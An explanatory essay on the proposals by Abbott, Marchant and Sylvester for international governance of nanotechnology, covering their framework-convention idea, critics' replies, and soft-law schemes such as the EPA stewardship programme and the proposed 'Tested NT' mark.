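# Abbott, Marchant and Sylvester on International Soft Law for Nanotechnology

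## Why did the authors want international oversight of nanotechnology?

Nanotechnology is the design and use of materials at a scale of roughly 1 to 100 nanometres (a nanometre is a billionth of a metre). In the early 2000s governments and companies began spending billions of dollars a year on it, and products went on sale before anyone could say with confidence which were safe. From 2006 three law professors at Arizona State University worked on how countries might oversee the technology together. Kenneth Abbott taught law and global studies, Gary Marchant taught the law and ethics of emerging technologies, and Douglas Sylvester taught law and technology. Over several years they shifted their emphasis from a treaty towards voluntary codes, standards and partnerships.

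Marchant and Sylvester first surveyed existing international arrangements in *Transnational Models for Regulation of Nanotechnology*, published in winter 2006. That December, all three proposed a treaty in *A Framework Convention for Nanotechnology?*, which appeared again in 2008 with replies from critics. *What Does the History of Technology Regulation Teach Us about Nano Oversight?* followed in winter 2009. *A New Soft Law Approach to Nanotechnology Oversight* and the handbook chapter *Transnational Regulation of Nanotechnology: Reality or Romanticism?* appeared in 2010. In 2012, Abbott and Marchant reviewed the voluntary schemes with the policy scholar Elizabeth Corley in *Soft Law Oversight Mechanisms for Nanotechnology*.

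The 2010 chapter argues that there are appealing reasons to harmonize national rules (make them the same or compatible). It also argues that formal international regulation is unlikely to be feasible soon, but that less formal governance may still bring some coordination.

### A technology whose risks nobody could measure

Materials often behave differently when they are very small. A tiny particle has a large surface area for its volume and is subject to quantum effects, so it usually reacts more readily than a larger piece of the same substance. Marchant (2013), in *Nanotechnology Regulation*, gives the example of gold, which is yellow and nearly inert in a ring but red and much more reactive at the nanoscale. Manufacturers used such properties in sunscreens, tennis rackets, car parts and odour-free socks, and researchers hoped for better cancer treatment and cleaner energy.

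The same properties also raised safety concerns. Very small particles might cross barriers that keep larger ones out, such as the placenta or the blood-brain barrier. Toxicologists usually estimate the danger of a new chemical by comparing its structure with those of known chemicals. This method did not seem to work for nanomaterials, because their hazard depended largely on size, surface area and surface chemistry. Single-walled carbon nanotubes alone came in an estimated 50,000 types, and test results for one type were of little use in predicting the hazards of another.

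Existing experiments gave conflicting results. Marchant and colleagues cite a 2008 pilot study in which carbon nanotubes placed in the abdominal cavity of mice had effects like those of asbestos. Other studies found almost no reaction, and some of the alarming ones used doses that people might never encounter. Kristen Kulinowski, who directed the International Council on Nanotechnology, said regulators had "just enough information to think there is an issue", but too little to decide what to do about it.

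Marchant and Sylvester thought some regulation was coming whatever scholars recommended, since governments were funding the research and activist groups were already calling for a moratorium. They also pointed out that clear rules can help an industry, because firms and investors then know what the law will allow, and uncertainty about this deters investment. But they warned that legislators who acted early might write poor rules out of ignorance and then find them very hard to amend.

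Public trust was a further reason, though a weaker one than safety, and the authors did not rely on it consistently. In 2009 Marchant and colleagues made it the first lesson of the history of technology regulation, citing the Three Mile Island nuclear accident and a death in a gene therapy trial among other examples. A year later, in the soft-law article, the same three authors called themselves "somewhat skeptical" that government inaction would damage public opinion of nanotechnology.

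### Hard law, soft law and command-and-control

Hard law means legally binding rules, such as statutes, regulations and treaties. Soft law means norms that set expectations of conduct without being legally binding, such as codes of conduct, guidelines and voluntary standards. In command-and-control regulation, the most familiar use of hard law, a government agency writes detailed requirements and threatens penalties for breaking them.

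In their 2012 review, Abbott and colleagues describe a continuum from hard law through soft law to political and social undertakings, and finally to no obligation at all. Soft law itself varies in strength. Their example is a former US Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) programme that offered fewer inspections and faster permits to firms that promised better environmental performance and adopted an approved management system. Joining was voluntary, but the programme looked much more like law than a vague code of conduct that no one backs. So a government that cannot yet write a binding rule still has many options.

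### Why ordinary regulation did not fit

In 2007 a coalition of forty-five nongovernmental organizations called for a regulatory regime specific to nanotechnology. Marchant and colleagues thought this would be futile in the near term and described the obstacles in detail.

Nobody agreed on a definition of nanotechnology. Almost any object contains some nanoscale particles, so a legal definition has to state what share of them makes a product "nano", and someone then has to measure that share in batches that vary. Firms might adjust a product to fall below the threshold. Marchant asks whether it is credible to count a particle of 99 nanometres as nanotechnology and leave out one of 101. In the United States, an agency's rule is unenforceable unless substantial evidence supports its factual conclusions. Without a settled definition, no agency could produce evidence that nanotechnology as a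 class was dangerous.

The European Commission adopted a definition anyway, in October 2011. A material qualifies if at least half of its particles, by number, measure between 1 and 100 nanometres in one or more dimensions. Marchant objects that this definition has many of the same problems. The cut-off is arbitrary, but so are plenty of other legal thresholds. The European case suggests that a government can overcome the lack of a definition by choosing one, whereas it can't make up for missing toxicity data that way.

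The missing data were the harder problem, because US regulators needed them before they could act. The Toxic Substances Control Act, which covers industrial chemicals, required a finding of "unreasonable risk". The Occupational Safety and Health Act, which covers workplaces, required a finding of "significant risk" based on a numerical estimate of the harm that a given exposure causes. Nobody could yet make such an estimate for nanomaterials. The thresholds in existing chemicals law also suited nanomaterials poorly, because both the US statute and its European counterpart set them by mass, and nanomaterials weigh very little.

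The speed of nanotechnology's development made matters worse. Companies announced new applications every week and were already moving from simple particles to sensors and multi-functional drugs. Marchant calls the mismatch between technology and law "the pacing problem", and the 2009 history article he wrote with colleagues blames both fast technology and slow law. After passing a statute, Congress may not revisit the subject for years or decades, while agencies face heavy analytical requirements and the threat of reversal in court. The article suggests expiry dates and compulsory periodic reviews as partial remedies. Rejeski (2008), director of the Project on Emerging Nanotechnologies in Washington, criticized the treaty proposal in a reply but shared the worry about pace. With more than $12 billion a year going into research and development, products were flooding the market and knowledge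 of their risks was unlikely to catch up. Rapid change is a problem for any detailed rule, including a voluntary standard, though voluntary standards are easier to rewrite.

Another question was whether size is a sensible basis for regulation. Terry Davies, a policy analyst who wrote widely on the subject, suggested that regulating nanotechnology as a category based on size was as rational as regulating all blue things together. If the law required safety tests for every nano product but none for a rival product with equal or greater risks, manufacturers would have reason to avoid nanomaterials or hide their use. Marchant and colleagues describe "Magic Nano", a bathroom cleaner that went on sale in Germany in 2006. Within days dozens of people complained of breathing injuries, several went to hospital, and activist groups called for a worldwide moratorium on nanotechnology. Public concern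 quickly faded after the German government announced that the product contained no nanotechnology, although the injuries were just as serious. The episode illustrates how the press and campaigners reacted to nanotechnology, but it is weaker evidence that regulators would discriminate against it. For that, the authors rely more on European food law, which imposes controls on genetically modified crops but not on crops given the same trait by chemical or nuclear mutation.

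Finally, if nanotechnology could improve cancer treatment and clean energy, strict rules that held it back might do more harm than the risks they avoided. Marchant and Sylvester make this argument against the precautionary principle, the maxim that it is better to be safe than sorry, which in its stronger form requires developers to prove a technology safe. They count at least nineteen versions of the principle and note that governments had used it to keep vitamin-fortified corn flakes off the market in the Netherlands and Norway. Their strongest argument is that uncertainty is greatest at the start, so a new technology could never pass the test, and the research that would resolve the uncertainty would never happen. This argument works against the strong version of the principle but is much weaker against a milder rule that requires some testing before sale.

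The National Academies' *Standards and Regulation* reports that Kulinowski, drawing on a 2008 Congressional Research Service paper, also listed similar obstacles. It adds that the information regulators need may be a trade secret.

Together, these arguments make a strong case against a single statute for all of nanotechnology, but a much weaker one against rules for particular materials. Regulators had been able to adopt narrower measures within existing frameworks. Abbott and colleagues report that by 2012 the EPA required makers of carbon nanotubes to notify it before marketing a new product or use, and the European Union had adopted labelling, notification and safety requirements for nanomaterials in cosmetics.

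### The case for harmonization

A single country can lack data and definitions, so these problems don't show that oversight should be international. The case for harmonization was separate and drew heavily on what had happened to genetically modified (GM) foods.

The authors wanted nanotechnology to avoid the kind of regulatory and trade disputes that had arisen over genetically modified (GM) foods. The United States and the European Union had regulated those foods differently, and their differences became entrenched. In 2003 the United States, Canada and Argentina brought a complaint at the World Trade Organization, alleging that European authorities were unduly delaying approvals. The US government estimated the cost to American corn producers at about $300 million a year. The complainants won, after the longest panel decision in the organization's history, but Marchant reports that the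 dispute continued. Europe later imposed costly testing on Chinese rice after finding an unapproved GM strain in some shipments, and in 2009 and 2010 the European Union, Japan and Brazil severely restricted imports of Canadian flax over trace amounts of another GM strain.

Marchant and Sylvester say that the GM industry suffered "precisely because of the disparate national approaches to its regulation". That seems too strong. A single world rule as strict as the European one would also have hurt the industry, perhaps more. The 2009 history article also says that much of the opposition to GM crops was ethical, social and religious. If European and American voters wanted different things, the differing laws partly reflected that, and a common rule would have overruled one side. The episode establishes only that divergent rules, once in place, are expensive and very hard to undo.

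A more practical reason was to spare multinational firms and regulators duplicate work. A company that sells in dozens of countries would prefer to run one worker-safety programme, design one label and prepare one set of test data. At least sixty nations had nanotechnology programmes, and their regulators would save effort if the best experts developed test methods once, instead of each country developing its own with a handful of toxicologists.

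That saving would matter most to poorer countries. Abbott and colleagues observed in the treaty proposal that developing countries often lack the resources and expertise to write their own regulations. A shared system would give them those rules. Marchant and Sylvester hoped it might also prevent "nano divides", in which advanced nations widen their lead in technology and regulation.

Pollution and dangerous goods also cross borders, and governments competing for factories may be tempted to relax their standards in a "race to the bottom". The authors present this race as a possibility and give no example of a country that attracted nanotechnology firms through lax rules.

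The appeal of harmonization has lasted. Feitshans (2025), in *Law and Policy of Nanotechnology*, still gives a section the heading "Harmonization is key".

### The case for leaving it to each country

Marchant and Sylvester also give arguments for national rules. These can reflect the social and cultural preferences of the people who live under them. They also serve as experiments. If one country requires premarket testing and another requires only disclosure, other countries can see which works better. A single international rule would prevent that comparison, and the loss is greatest when nobody knows the right answer, as was the case with nanotechnology. The uncertainty they describe is therefore one of the better arguments against making rules uniform early.

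History gives national regulation some support. Most new technologies have been regulated only nationally, and Marchant and Sylvester name computing, medicine and pharmaceuticals as industries that flourished without coordinated transnational rules. Pharmaceuticals are an awkward example, because Marchant's 2013 article describes a standing conference in which the drug regulators and trade associations of the United States, the European Union and Japan agree on common guidelines. The members then adopt these into national law with whatever changes they think appropriate. That looks like a fair amount of coordination, and it leaves room for local differences.

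Much of the disagreement is about timing. The political scientist Francis Fukuyama had argued that nations must develop their own rules for biotechnology before they try to build an international system. Marchant draws the opposite lesson from GM foods, where countries' differences had become politically and legally entrenched by the time they tried to harmonize their rules. He therefore thinks regulators should first set up ways of working together and settle the substance afterwards. This answers part of the objection about experiments, because countries that share information early can still try different approaches. The same reasoning was behind the framework convention, a treaty that creates institutions first and leaves most duties for later.

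In 2006 the three authors thought harmonization should be possible because many governments' first responses to nanotechnology were comparable. In their 2010 chapter, they warned that the time for progress might be running out. Yet when Marchant compared the United States, the European Union and South Korea in 2013, he found their policies still relatively consistent, with all three relying mainly on existing laws plus guidance and voluntary measures. Closer coordination was therefore still possible, and even without a treaty, these three leading jurisdictions had so far avoided a split like the one over GM foods.

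## How would a framework convention for nanotechnology have worked?

The treaty that Abbott and colleagues proposed in December 2006 would have set up institutions, obliged governments to share what they knew about risks, and left almost all rules about nanotechnology to later agreements. Abbott and colleagues reasoned that governments could accept such a treaty while the science was unsettled, and would then have a forum for making rules once the science improved.

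### Four requirements

Abbott, Marchant and Sylvester thought any regulation of nanotechnology had to be flexible, because the technology would change dramatically within a decade or two and nobody could foresee many of its uses or risks. It also had to be innovative, because exposure limits and product bans require data that regulators did not have. Disclosure, guidelines for safe handling and product stewardship (in which manufacturers look after the safety of their products from production to disposal) require less data, but they only work if scientists and firms cooperate. Finally, regulation had to be international, to avoid a repeat of the trade disputes over GM foods.

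It also had to be official, with governments in charge. Abbott, Marchant and Sylvester thought unexpected incidents were almost certain, and that it would be too late to create an official body after one had happened. They wanted a body that could state the risks with authority and regulate if necessary. They also doubted that the public would trust purely voluntary controls.

Only this last requirement points clearly to a treaty, since standards and codes of conduct can be flexible, innovative and international without one. Abbott and colleagues seem to have held it less firmly by August 2008, when they published a shorter version of the article. In that version they write that regulation must "ultimately" be official, and they call informal forums valuable at that stage of the technology's development.

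### A treaty that starts nearly empty

A framework convention is a way of arranging a treaty and has no special legal status. Governments begin by negotiating and ratifying a short binding agreement, with as many members as possible. The agreement defines the subject, states the aims and some general principles, sets the procedure for later decisions, and creates institutions, usually including a conference of the parties (a regular meeting of the member governments). At this stage, members' duties to address the problem itself are vague, perhaps only to take "appropriate measures" at home, but their duties to do research, exchange information and report can be quite detailed.

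As evidence accumulates, the members negotiate protocols, which are further agreements that add duties on one product or part of the problem. They can also add duties through technical annexes. The Council of Europe's 2024 treaty on AI is a framework convention.

Abbott and colleagues give two reasons why a framework convention might succeed where an ordinary treaty would stall. First, a government that doubts there is a problem gives up little by signing. Once it has joined, its officials take part in the research and discussions, and they may come to accept stronger duties than they would have at the outset. Second, protocols should take less time than a new treaty because the members have already agreed on institutions and procedure. Abbott and colleagues quote the international lawyer Daniel Bodansky, who observed this pattern in the treaties on air pollution and the ozone layer. Sceptical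 states let those conventions through because they contained no specific commitments, and protocols followed more quickly when the evidence grew stronger. Governments adopted the ozone convention in March 1985 and its Montreal Protocol in September 1987.

For nanotechnology, the authors suggested the following parts:

- An intergovernmental scientific committee would publish regular assessments of what researchers did and did not know about the risks of particular products, and of the best ways to control them.
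- Each government would collect and publish data on what it was doing at home.
- Governments and industry would run a stewardship programme together. Governments would negotiate minimum requirements with firms, operate a reporting system for companies and oversee how the firms carried out the programme.
- Working groups would cover subjects such as workplaces, the environment, food and medicine, and a separate committee would represent industry.
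- Advocacy groups and members of the public would be able to follow the work and contribute to it.

The authors also mention education, training and perhaps the transfer of technology to poorer countries.

Suppose the treaty is in force and a laboratory in one member country finds that rats develop scarred lungs after inhaling long, stiff carbon nanotubes. The country's government must report the finding, so regulators in every other member country hear of it. The scientific committee gathers the other studies, concludes that long tubes are probably dangerous above a certain exposure and short ones probably are not, and explains how sure it is. Meanwhile, the working group on workplaces issues voluntary advice on ventilation and masks. The conference of the parties then negotiates a protocol that obliges members to limit workers' exposure to long nanotubes, with a later deadline for poorer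 countries. Governments that ratify the protocol put the limit into national law. When better measurements arrive a few years later, the members tighten the limit by changing a technical annex.

The steps before the protocol are fairly easy to believe, but the scheme could fail at the protocol itself, because a government with a large nanotube industry could decline to ratify it. Abbott, Marchant and Sylvester accept this, and even count the freedom to choose among protocols as a way to keep membership broad. But if the United States joined a protocol and China did not, national rules would split in the way they wanted a treaty to prevent.

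### What the authors took from five precedents

The closest model was the United Nations climate convention, which negotiators finished in eighteen months and 154 countries signed in 1992. Its only emissions target was a nonbinding aim for industrialized countries to return to their 1990 levels by 2000. Five years later, its conference of the parties produced the Kyoto Protocol, which required those countries to cut emissions. Abbott, Marchant and Sylvester concluded that governments can start a process while they are still uncertain about the science, and that compulsory national inventories of emissions give later negotiators data to work from. They also admired the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC), which assesses climate research for governments. Sceptical governments, such as those of the United States and Saudi Arabia, found its conclusions harder to dismiss because they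 had taken part in its work.

Abbott, Marchant and Sylvester conceded that the UN climate convention had not been "an overwhelming substantive success", and twenty years later it still has not been. The United States never ratified the Kyoto Protocol, which took effect only in 2005. In 2015 the members adopted the Paris Agreement, under which each country sets its own target. Global emissions were far higher in 2024 than in 1992. The convention has kept almost every government negotiating for three decades, which is the minimum the framework method is meant to achieve. The larger hope, that participants would learn from the process and come to make sufficient commitments, has not been met.

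The World Health Organization's tobacco convention of 2003 went further than its planners expected. Allyn Taylor and Ruth Roemer, who drew up its legal strategy, had warned that a framework convention might bring delay and that political pressure might fade after the first agreement. But negotiators wrote specific duties into the convention itself, including health warnings on packets, disclosure of ingredients and, where national constitutions allowed, bans on advertising. By 2006 it had 137 parties. Abbott, Marchant and Sylvester took this as a sign that specific duties need not deter governments from joining. That lesson transfers poorly to nanotechnology, because nobody in public health doubted by 2003 that smoking kills, whereas the nanotechnology proposal was to act before anyone knew what the harm was.

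The tobacco convention has since grown to more than 180 members, but its protocols have come slowly. In February 2006 the members set up working groups for protocols on illicit trade and cross-border advertising. The illicit trade protocol took effect in 2018, more than twelve years later. The members agreed on guidelines for cross-border advertising but never produced a protocol. That would have been a long delay for nanotechnology, whose makers announced new applications every week. The ozone protocol came quickly, but it seems to be the exception, and the evidence of ozone damage was unusually clear.

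The Allied governments intended the General Agreement on Tariffs and Trade (GATT) of 1947 as a stopgap until a full trade organization existed, not as a framework. That organization never came into being because the US Congress did not approve it. GATT rested on little more than the principle that each member should offer all the others the same terms. Members then negotiated in repeated rounds, one of which cut customs duties by an average of 35 per cent, until they founded the World Trade Organization in 1994. Abbott, Marchant and Sylvester conclude that a modest agreement can grow. They also report that many of the side agreements bound only the countries that chose to sign them, and that critics came to consider this a serious fault. A nanotechnology convention with optional protocols would have had the same fault.

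Abbott, Marchant and Sylvester took a model of public participation from the European Union's Water Framework Directive of 2000. The directive set a general goal of "good water status" by 2015 and left member states to plan for each river basin in stages. It required them to publish their drafts, allow time for comment and encourage "active involvement" by everyone with an interest. The directive is a useful guide to public consultation but weak evidence about treaties, because European Union courts can enforce a directive against a member state, and a nanotechnology convention would have had nothing comparable.

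The fifth precedent, the Internet Corporation for Assigned Names and Numbers (ICANN), served as a warning. ICANN is a private nonprofit that coordinates internet addresses and domain names. It took over this role from the US government in 1998, under an agreement with the Department of Commerce. Its founders hoped that a private body would react faster than a governmental one. Critics complained that it was secretive and unaccountable, and in 2002 its own board concluded that "a purely private organization will not work". In 2005 a United Nations working group proposed several ways to govern the internet, none of which gave ICANN much of a role. The authors concluded that a private body lacks the legitimacy to make regulatory policy for a fast-moving technology. They expected a government-run institution to eventually absorb or largely replace ICANN, and Abbott and colleagues repeated the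 forecast in 2008.

The US government announced in 2014 that it would give up its role overseeing ICANN, and that it would reject any plan to hand that role to other governments or an intergovernmental body. Its contract with ICANN lapsed in October 2016, and oversight passed to ICANN's own community of companies, technical experts, civil society groups and governments. ICANN remains a private nonprofit, and governments advise it through a committee.

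This matters because Abbott, Marchant and Sylvester used ICANN as their main evidence that oversight has to be official. ICANN now supports a much narrower claim, since a private body can evidently govern something important across borders for decades with governments in an advisory role. But ICANN had the US government's backing for its first eighteen years, and people have strong reasons to follow its rules because every website depends on the system it coordinates. A private body for nanotube safety would have had neither advantage, so ICANN's survival is no evidence that such a body could have made a reluctant manufacturer pay for tests. The IPCC is better evidence for official status, but only for bodies that assess science, since it makes no rules.

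### Was nanotechnology easier to regulate than the climate?

Abbott, Marchant and Sylvester argued that a nanotechnology treaty, though it might sound far-fetched, should be easier to achieve than an agreement on climate change. Climate rules impose large costs on established industries, set oil producers against low-lying islands, and raise the question of who should pay for past emissions. Nanotechnology was new, so regulation would apply mostly to future products and nobody would have to answer for the past. They also thought that countries' interests differed less, because all of them wanted safe and beneficial development.

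They were probably right about the costs, but governments also have to want a treaty. By 1992 many governments believed that climate change would do serious harm. Falkner and Jaspers (2012) point out in *Regulating Nanotechnologies* that no one had conclusive evidence that nanomaterials had injured anybody, although a Chinese toxicologist had made a disputed claim about the deaths of two workers. Because nanotechnology was new, governments did not have to fight an established industry, but they also had little reason to negotiate.

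Countries' interests also differed more than Abbott, Marchant and Sylvester supposed. When the European Commission suggested an international code of good conduct for research, the United States and others were sceptical. At a meeting on chemical safety in Dakar in 2008, developing countries and advocacy groups wanted to call for a global code of conduct. Industrialized countries, led by the United Kingdom, objected, and the final statement proposed only to evaluate whether such codes were feasible. Agreeing on a binding treaty would presumably have been harder than agreeing on these voluntary codes.

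The outcome doesn't support the proposal either. Falkner (2010), in *International Coordination and Cooperation*, reported that nobody had begun work on a treaty for nanomaterials, and found "little, if any, interest" in one. Governments might have agreed on rules quite easily if talks had started, but somebody had to start them. The United Nations General Assembly ordered the climate negotiations and the World Health Organization ran the tobacco ones, while Abbott and colleagues did not name anyone to convene talks on nanotechnology.

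### Why no government took it up

The 2008 version appeared with three replies. One respondent, Brent Blackwelder, thought the risks too great to wait for a negotiation and wanted a moratorium first. The other two liked the idea of a framework convention but doubted that governments would take it up soon.

In *Regulation, Governance, and Nanotechnology*, Lynn Bergeson objected mainly to the treaty's timing. She ran a Washington law firm that dealt with the approval and regulation of chemical and nanoscale products. She pointed to work already under way at the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD), a group of mostly rich countries, and at the International Organization for Standardization (ISO). The OECD alone had six projects on nanomaterials, including a shared research database and safety testing of representative materials. She thought these efforts already formed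 a loose international framework that met three of the four requirements and fell short only on official status. She argued that treaty talks would take time and money from the same few experts and bring "divisive rancor", which might even threaten the technology's commercial survival. She thought a treaty would probably be appropriate later.

The worry about diverting scarce experts is reasonable and more convincing than the suggestion that a debate could sink the technology, for which she offers no evidence. But the existing work covered less than a convention would have. Falkner and Jaspers observe that the OECD groups did the scientific groundwork for assessing risks but did not address what to do about them. They also think the OECD's restricted membership made it an unlikely forum for global rules.

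Rejeski, in *Comment on A Framework Convention for Nanotechnology?*, was more pessimistic about governments. Many countries with national nanotechnology programmes treated the technology as a matter of prestige. Advisers had told the US Congress that other countries were "aggressively chasing the U.S. leadership position". Such rivalry makes it hard to win support for regulation, because opponents can present it as surrender to a competitor. Most governments were also content to wait and assume that existing laws would be adequate.

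Rejeski's best evidence is the record of the international dialogue on responsible nanotechnology. Representatives of 25 countries and the European Union met in Virginia in June 2004. A preparatory meeting followed in Brussels in 2005, then full meetings in Japan in 2006 and Brussels in March 2008. Participants tried to write a simple, high-level code of conduct, but after four years they had no binding code or agreement. This is discouraging, but an informal dialogue without a mandate or a deadline is a poor test of what a formal negotiation could do with both, as the climate negotiators had.

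Rejeski could imagine a convention growing out of a deal between the European Union and the United States, pressure from firms that feared a patchwork of rules, or a series of accidents, since disasters had often prompted environmental and health laws. If none of these led to a convention, he suggested treating nanotechnology as a missed opportunity and preparing for synthetic biology instead.

By 2010 Abbott, Marchant and Sylvester, who had proposed the convention, had moved much closer to their critics' views. In their handbook chapter they acknowledged that the early calls for harmonization had achieved very little, and they no longer thought formal international regulation was likely to be feasible soon. Falkner and Jaspers cite the chapter in support of the view that cooperation stays tentative and exploratory while countries' interests and capacities are uncertain.

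In 2012 Abbott and colleagues blamed the slow progress of regulation on difficulties with the technology, such as its pace and the missing data. These difficulties explain why nobody could have written a good protocol, but not why nobody wanted a framework convention, which Abbott and colleagues had designed for those conditions. Marchant added a obstacle in 2013 that explains this better, which is that industrial countries already had well-developed laws on chemicals, food, medicines and workplaces, and regulatory programmes tend to continue along the path they have started on. A government that can stretch an existing law, even awkwardly, has less need of a new treaty.

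In their 2006 proposal, Abbott and colleagues treated uncertainty as the reason to choose a framework convention, because governments that cannot judge a risk can still agree to study it together. Falkner and Jaspers, two political scientists who drew on 68 interviews with regulators, legislators, companies and others, agree that uncertainty makes cooperation more useful, but they argue that it also makes cooperation harder to achieve. Governments that do not know how large a risk is will want to develop their own approach first, and will hesitate to commit resources to an international regime that may turn out to be unnecessary.

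The disagreement is about whether countries would readily sign an almost empty treaty. Such a treaty may well cost little money, but agreeing on it is politically harder than it looks, because even an empty framework has to state its principles, and the 2006 article offers precaution as an example. According to Falkner and Jaspers, the United States and the European Union had disagreed about precaution for years. They argue that when evidence is missing, the choice between waiting and acting early depends on values and economic interests, so research alone cannot settle it. Rejeski had already predicted that the United States would not support the European Commission's own code of conduct because the code emphasized precaution. The opening stage of a framework convention, which the authors expected to be the easy part, would therefore have begun with one of the hardest arguments in the field.

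Falkner and Jaspers recommended building cooperation piece by piece, starting with shared research and test methods, then moving towards common principles for handling risks and helping developing countries to regulate. Some of this was already happening without a treaty. In May 2009 a conference under a voluntary United Nations programme on chemicals, which involved more than 160 countries, adopted a resolution recommending more information exchange and safety research on nanomaterials. The first stage of a framework convention would have provided roughly the same, along with a duty to report and a procedure for turning the findings into binding rules.

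## What did the authors propose instead of a treaty, and did soft law work?

In the last part of their 2010 handbook chapter, Abbott, Marchant and Sylvester turned to less formal kinds of governance, which they thought might still promote international coordination of nanotechnology regulation, "if not harmonization". Two countries that coordinate without harmonizing can have different requirements, but their regulators share information and may use the same test methods. A company that sells carbon nanotubes in both countries may still need two labels, but it might not have to repeat every animal study.

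In the chapter, "governance" means oversight that relies more on disclosure, incentives and market pressure than on orders. The rules are often negotiable or nonbinding, and private bodies, including the regulated firms, help write and implement them.

### Sharing out the work of regulation

Transnational new governance is cross-border regulation in which governments, firms and civil society share authority and much of the rule-making is soft law. Abbott had developed much of the theory with the political scientist Duncan Snidal. Abbott and Marchant (2012) applied it to nanotechnology in *Transnational New Governance and the International Coordination of Nanotechnology Oversight*. The approach also includes binding rules, so the state still has a role.

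Abbott and Snidal drew a governance triangle to compare oversight schemes. Its corners stand for states, firms and civil society organizations, and the larger a group's share in creating and running a scheme, the closer the scheme is to that group's corner. A government's code belongs near the state corner, and a scheme that all three groups run together belongs in the middle. The positions are only estimates, but they help predict what a scheme will be good at. For example, a group of companies understands its production processes and can give orders to its own staff, though outsiders may doubt its independence. A government agency has legal authority but may not know which firms use the technology.

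Abbott and Snidal also divide regulation into five tasks: drawing attention to a problem (agenda setting), agreeing on what firms should do (negotiation of standards), helping them do it (implementation), checking whether they have done it (monitoring), and rewarding or penalizing them (enforcement). Enforcement is particularly hard for a voluntary scheme. Customers, investors or insurers may favour firms that take part, but these groups find it difficult to organize and to judge a new technology.

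The main alternative is the shadow of the state, the threat that government will impose binding rules if voluntary ones fail. Abbott and colleagues point out in their 2012 review that a government may need more certainty than it has to make that threat believable. This is awkward because uncertainty was the main reason for using soft law.

### A code, a standard and a partnership

In February 2008, the European Commission adopted a code of conduct for nanotechnology research. It asked member states to encourage research bodies to follow seven principles: meaning, sustainability, precaution, inclusiveness, excellence, innovation and accountability. For instance, research should be comprehensible to the public and serve the well-being of individuals and society. Most laboratories would say they comply with that principle, and it is hard to see how an inspector would check. The Commission concluded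 that few people knew of the code and that it was so general that it was difficult to apply.

The Responsible NanoCode, which four British partners including the Royal Society launched the same year, was a little more demanding. Firms would comply with its seven principles or explain why they had not. But the project refused money from companies with a commercial interest in nanotechnology, and work slowed when the recession reduced public and charitable funding. The GoodNanoGuide, a website of advice on safe handling, did rely on industry money, and its director acknowledged that this reduced its credibility with some groups.

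Technical standards have a narrower purpose and have lasted better. ISO set up its nanotechnology committee, TC 229, in 2005, and Marchant counted 30 published standards by December 2012. Many of them define terms or specify how to measure and describe materials. This matters because regulators cannot easily compare toxicity results if their laboratories measure particle size differently. The committee also moved closer to regulation in 2008 with a technical report on health and safety in workplaces that handle nanomaterials, though ISO technical reports give guidance and contain no requirements.

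The chemical company DuPont and the campaign group Environmental Defense published the final version of the Nano Risk Framework in 2007, two years after their heads wrote a joint article in the *Wall Street Journal*. A firm that uses the framework describes a material and its intended use, then profiles it from manufacture to disposal. It evaluates the risks, compares ways of controlling them, records its decision and later reviews it. If data are missing, the firm has to say so and explain how it dealt with the gap. DuPont tried the framework on three nanomaterials and shared the documentation.

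A plant manager could follow these steps, unlike the European code. But the framework lets each firm choose its own safety target, and critics thought it too onerous for small firms. People had downloaded it about 10,000 times by March 2011, yet Abbott and colleagues found little public information about how firms used it or what changed as a result.

Abbott and colleagues place the framework on the side of the triangle between firms and civil society because no government was a partner, although Bowman (2018) lists it as a public-private partnership. Two private organizations wrote the framework, and in 2011 ISO used it as the basis for its own document on nanomaterial risk evaluation, without waiting for governments to agree on a treaty.

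### The EPA asks companies for data

The US government tried voluntary reporting through EPA's Nanoscale Materials Stewardship Program. EPA began developing the program in 2006, launched it in January 2008 and ended it in December 2009. According to EPA's *Nanoscale Materials Stewardship Program Interim Report* (2009), its purpose was to provide a firmer scientific foundation for regulatory decisions. In the basic part, companies submitted what they already knew about a material's properties, hazards, uses and exposure. In the in-depth part, EPA invited them to produce new data by testing their materials.

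Thirty-one companies joined the basic part and reported on 132 materials, but only four joined the in-depth part. In the interim report, EPA estimated that companies had failed to report about 90 per cent of the nanomaterials likely to be on the US market. Many of the submissions also lacked data on exposure or hazard. The Environmental Defense Fund, in *EPA's Voluntary Reporting Program Fails to Deliver Data Needed to Determine Safety* (2009), noted that EPA had identified more than 1,000 such nanomaterials, so even the final 132 would be at most about 13 per cent of them. A similar British programme attracted 13 companies.

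The programme did best at agenda setting, the first of the five tasks. EPA consulted widely beforehand and said the submissions gave it a considerably better understanding of the industry. The programme did not try to negotiate standards, because it asked firms for information rather than telling them how to handle nanomaterials.

Implementation was weak. EPA offered an optional reporting form, but the agency had no good list of firms that handled nanomaterials and so could not approach them effectively. The industry was also too varied for one or two trade associations to represent. There was little effective monitoring, since firms could leave out important data and many claimed confidentiality for some of what they sent, which limited outside scrutiny. With no enforcement, companies faced no penalty for staying out and gained at best some goodwill by joining.

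For many firms, staying out was probably sensible. Taking part could attract attention from regulators, campaigners, journalists and perhaps plaintiffs' lawyers, and companies were unsure how EPA would use their data. Some did not know whether their products met the programme's definition of nanotechnology, and others did not want their products called nanotechnology. Abbott and colleagues took many of these explanations from industry and government participants at a conference in Arizona in March 2011, so they are informed opinion rather than survey results.

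Still, the fear of attention had some basis. In 2009, the law blog Technology Law Source reported in *Interim Report Lukewarm Response to EPA's Nanoscale Material Stewardship Program* that EPA had found 18 materials in the submissions that might count as new chemicals and require notice before manufacture. The companies that volunteered had exposed themselves to a possible legal problem that competitors avoided by keeping quiet.

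EPA got more cooperation from companies when it used its binding powers. It adopted a policy of requiring a 90-day inhalation study for each new carbon nanotube product, and in March 2010 twelve companies responded by forming the NanoSafety Consortium for Carbon. They proposed to test a representative set of materials together, which would cost them less and still give EPA useful data. Abbott and colleagues thought this group had strong potential because its aims were narrow and its members would benefit.

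### A mark for tested products

Marchant and colleagues concluded in 2010 that a voluntary scheme had to give firms something valuable in return. They proposed a government-supervised certification mark, "Tested NT", which a company could put on a particular product after meeting requirements for disclosure, premarket toxicity testing, risk management and post-market surveillance.

Suppose a company wanted the mark for a sunscreen. It would first disclose the product's characteristics, its intended use and any data on risk, none of which it could withhold as confidential business information. It would then run at least one toxicity test from an approved list, probably an animal study of skin exposure, because the test had to match the most likely route of human exposure. Worrying results could lead to further tests. The company and the supervising agency would agree on safety measures, such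 as monitoring the air that factory workers breathed, and publish them. Once the sunscreen was on sale, the company would have to collect reports of harm and sponsor studies of exposed people. If it didn't, the agency could order it to remove the mark.

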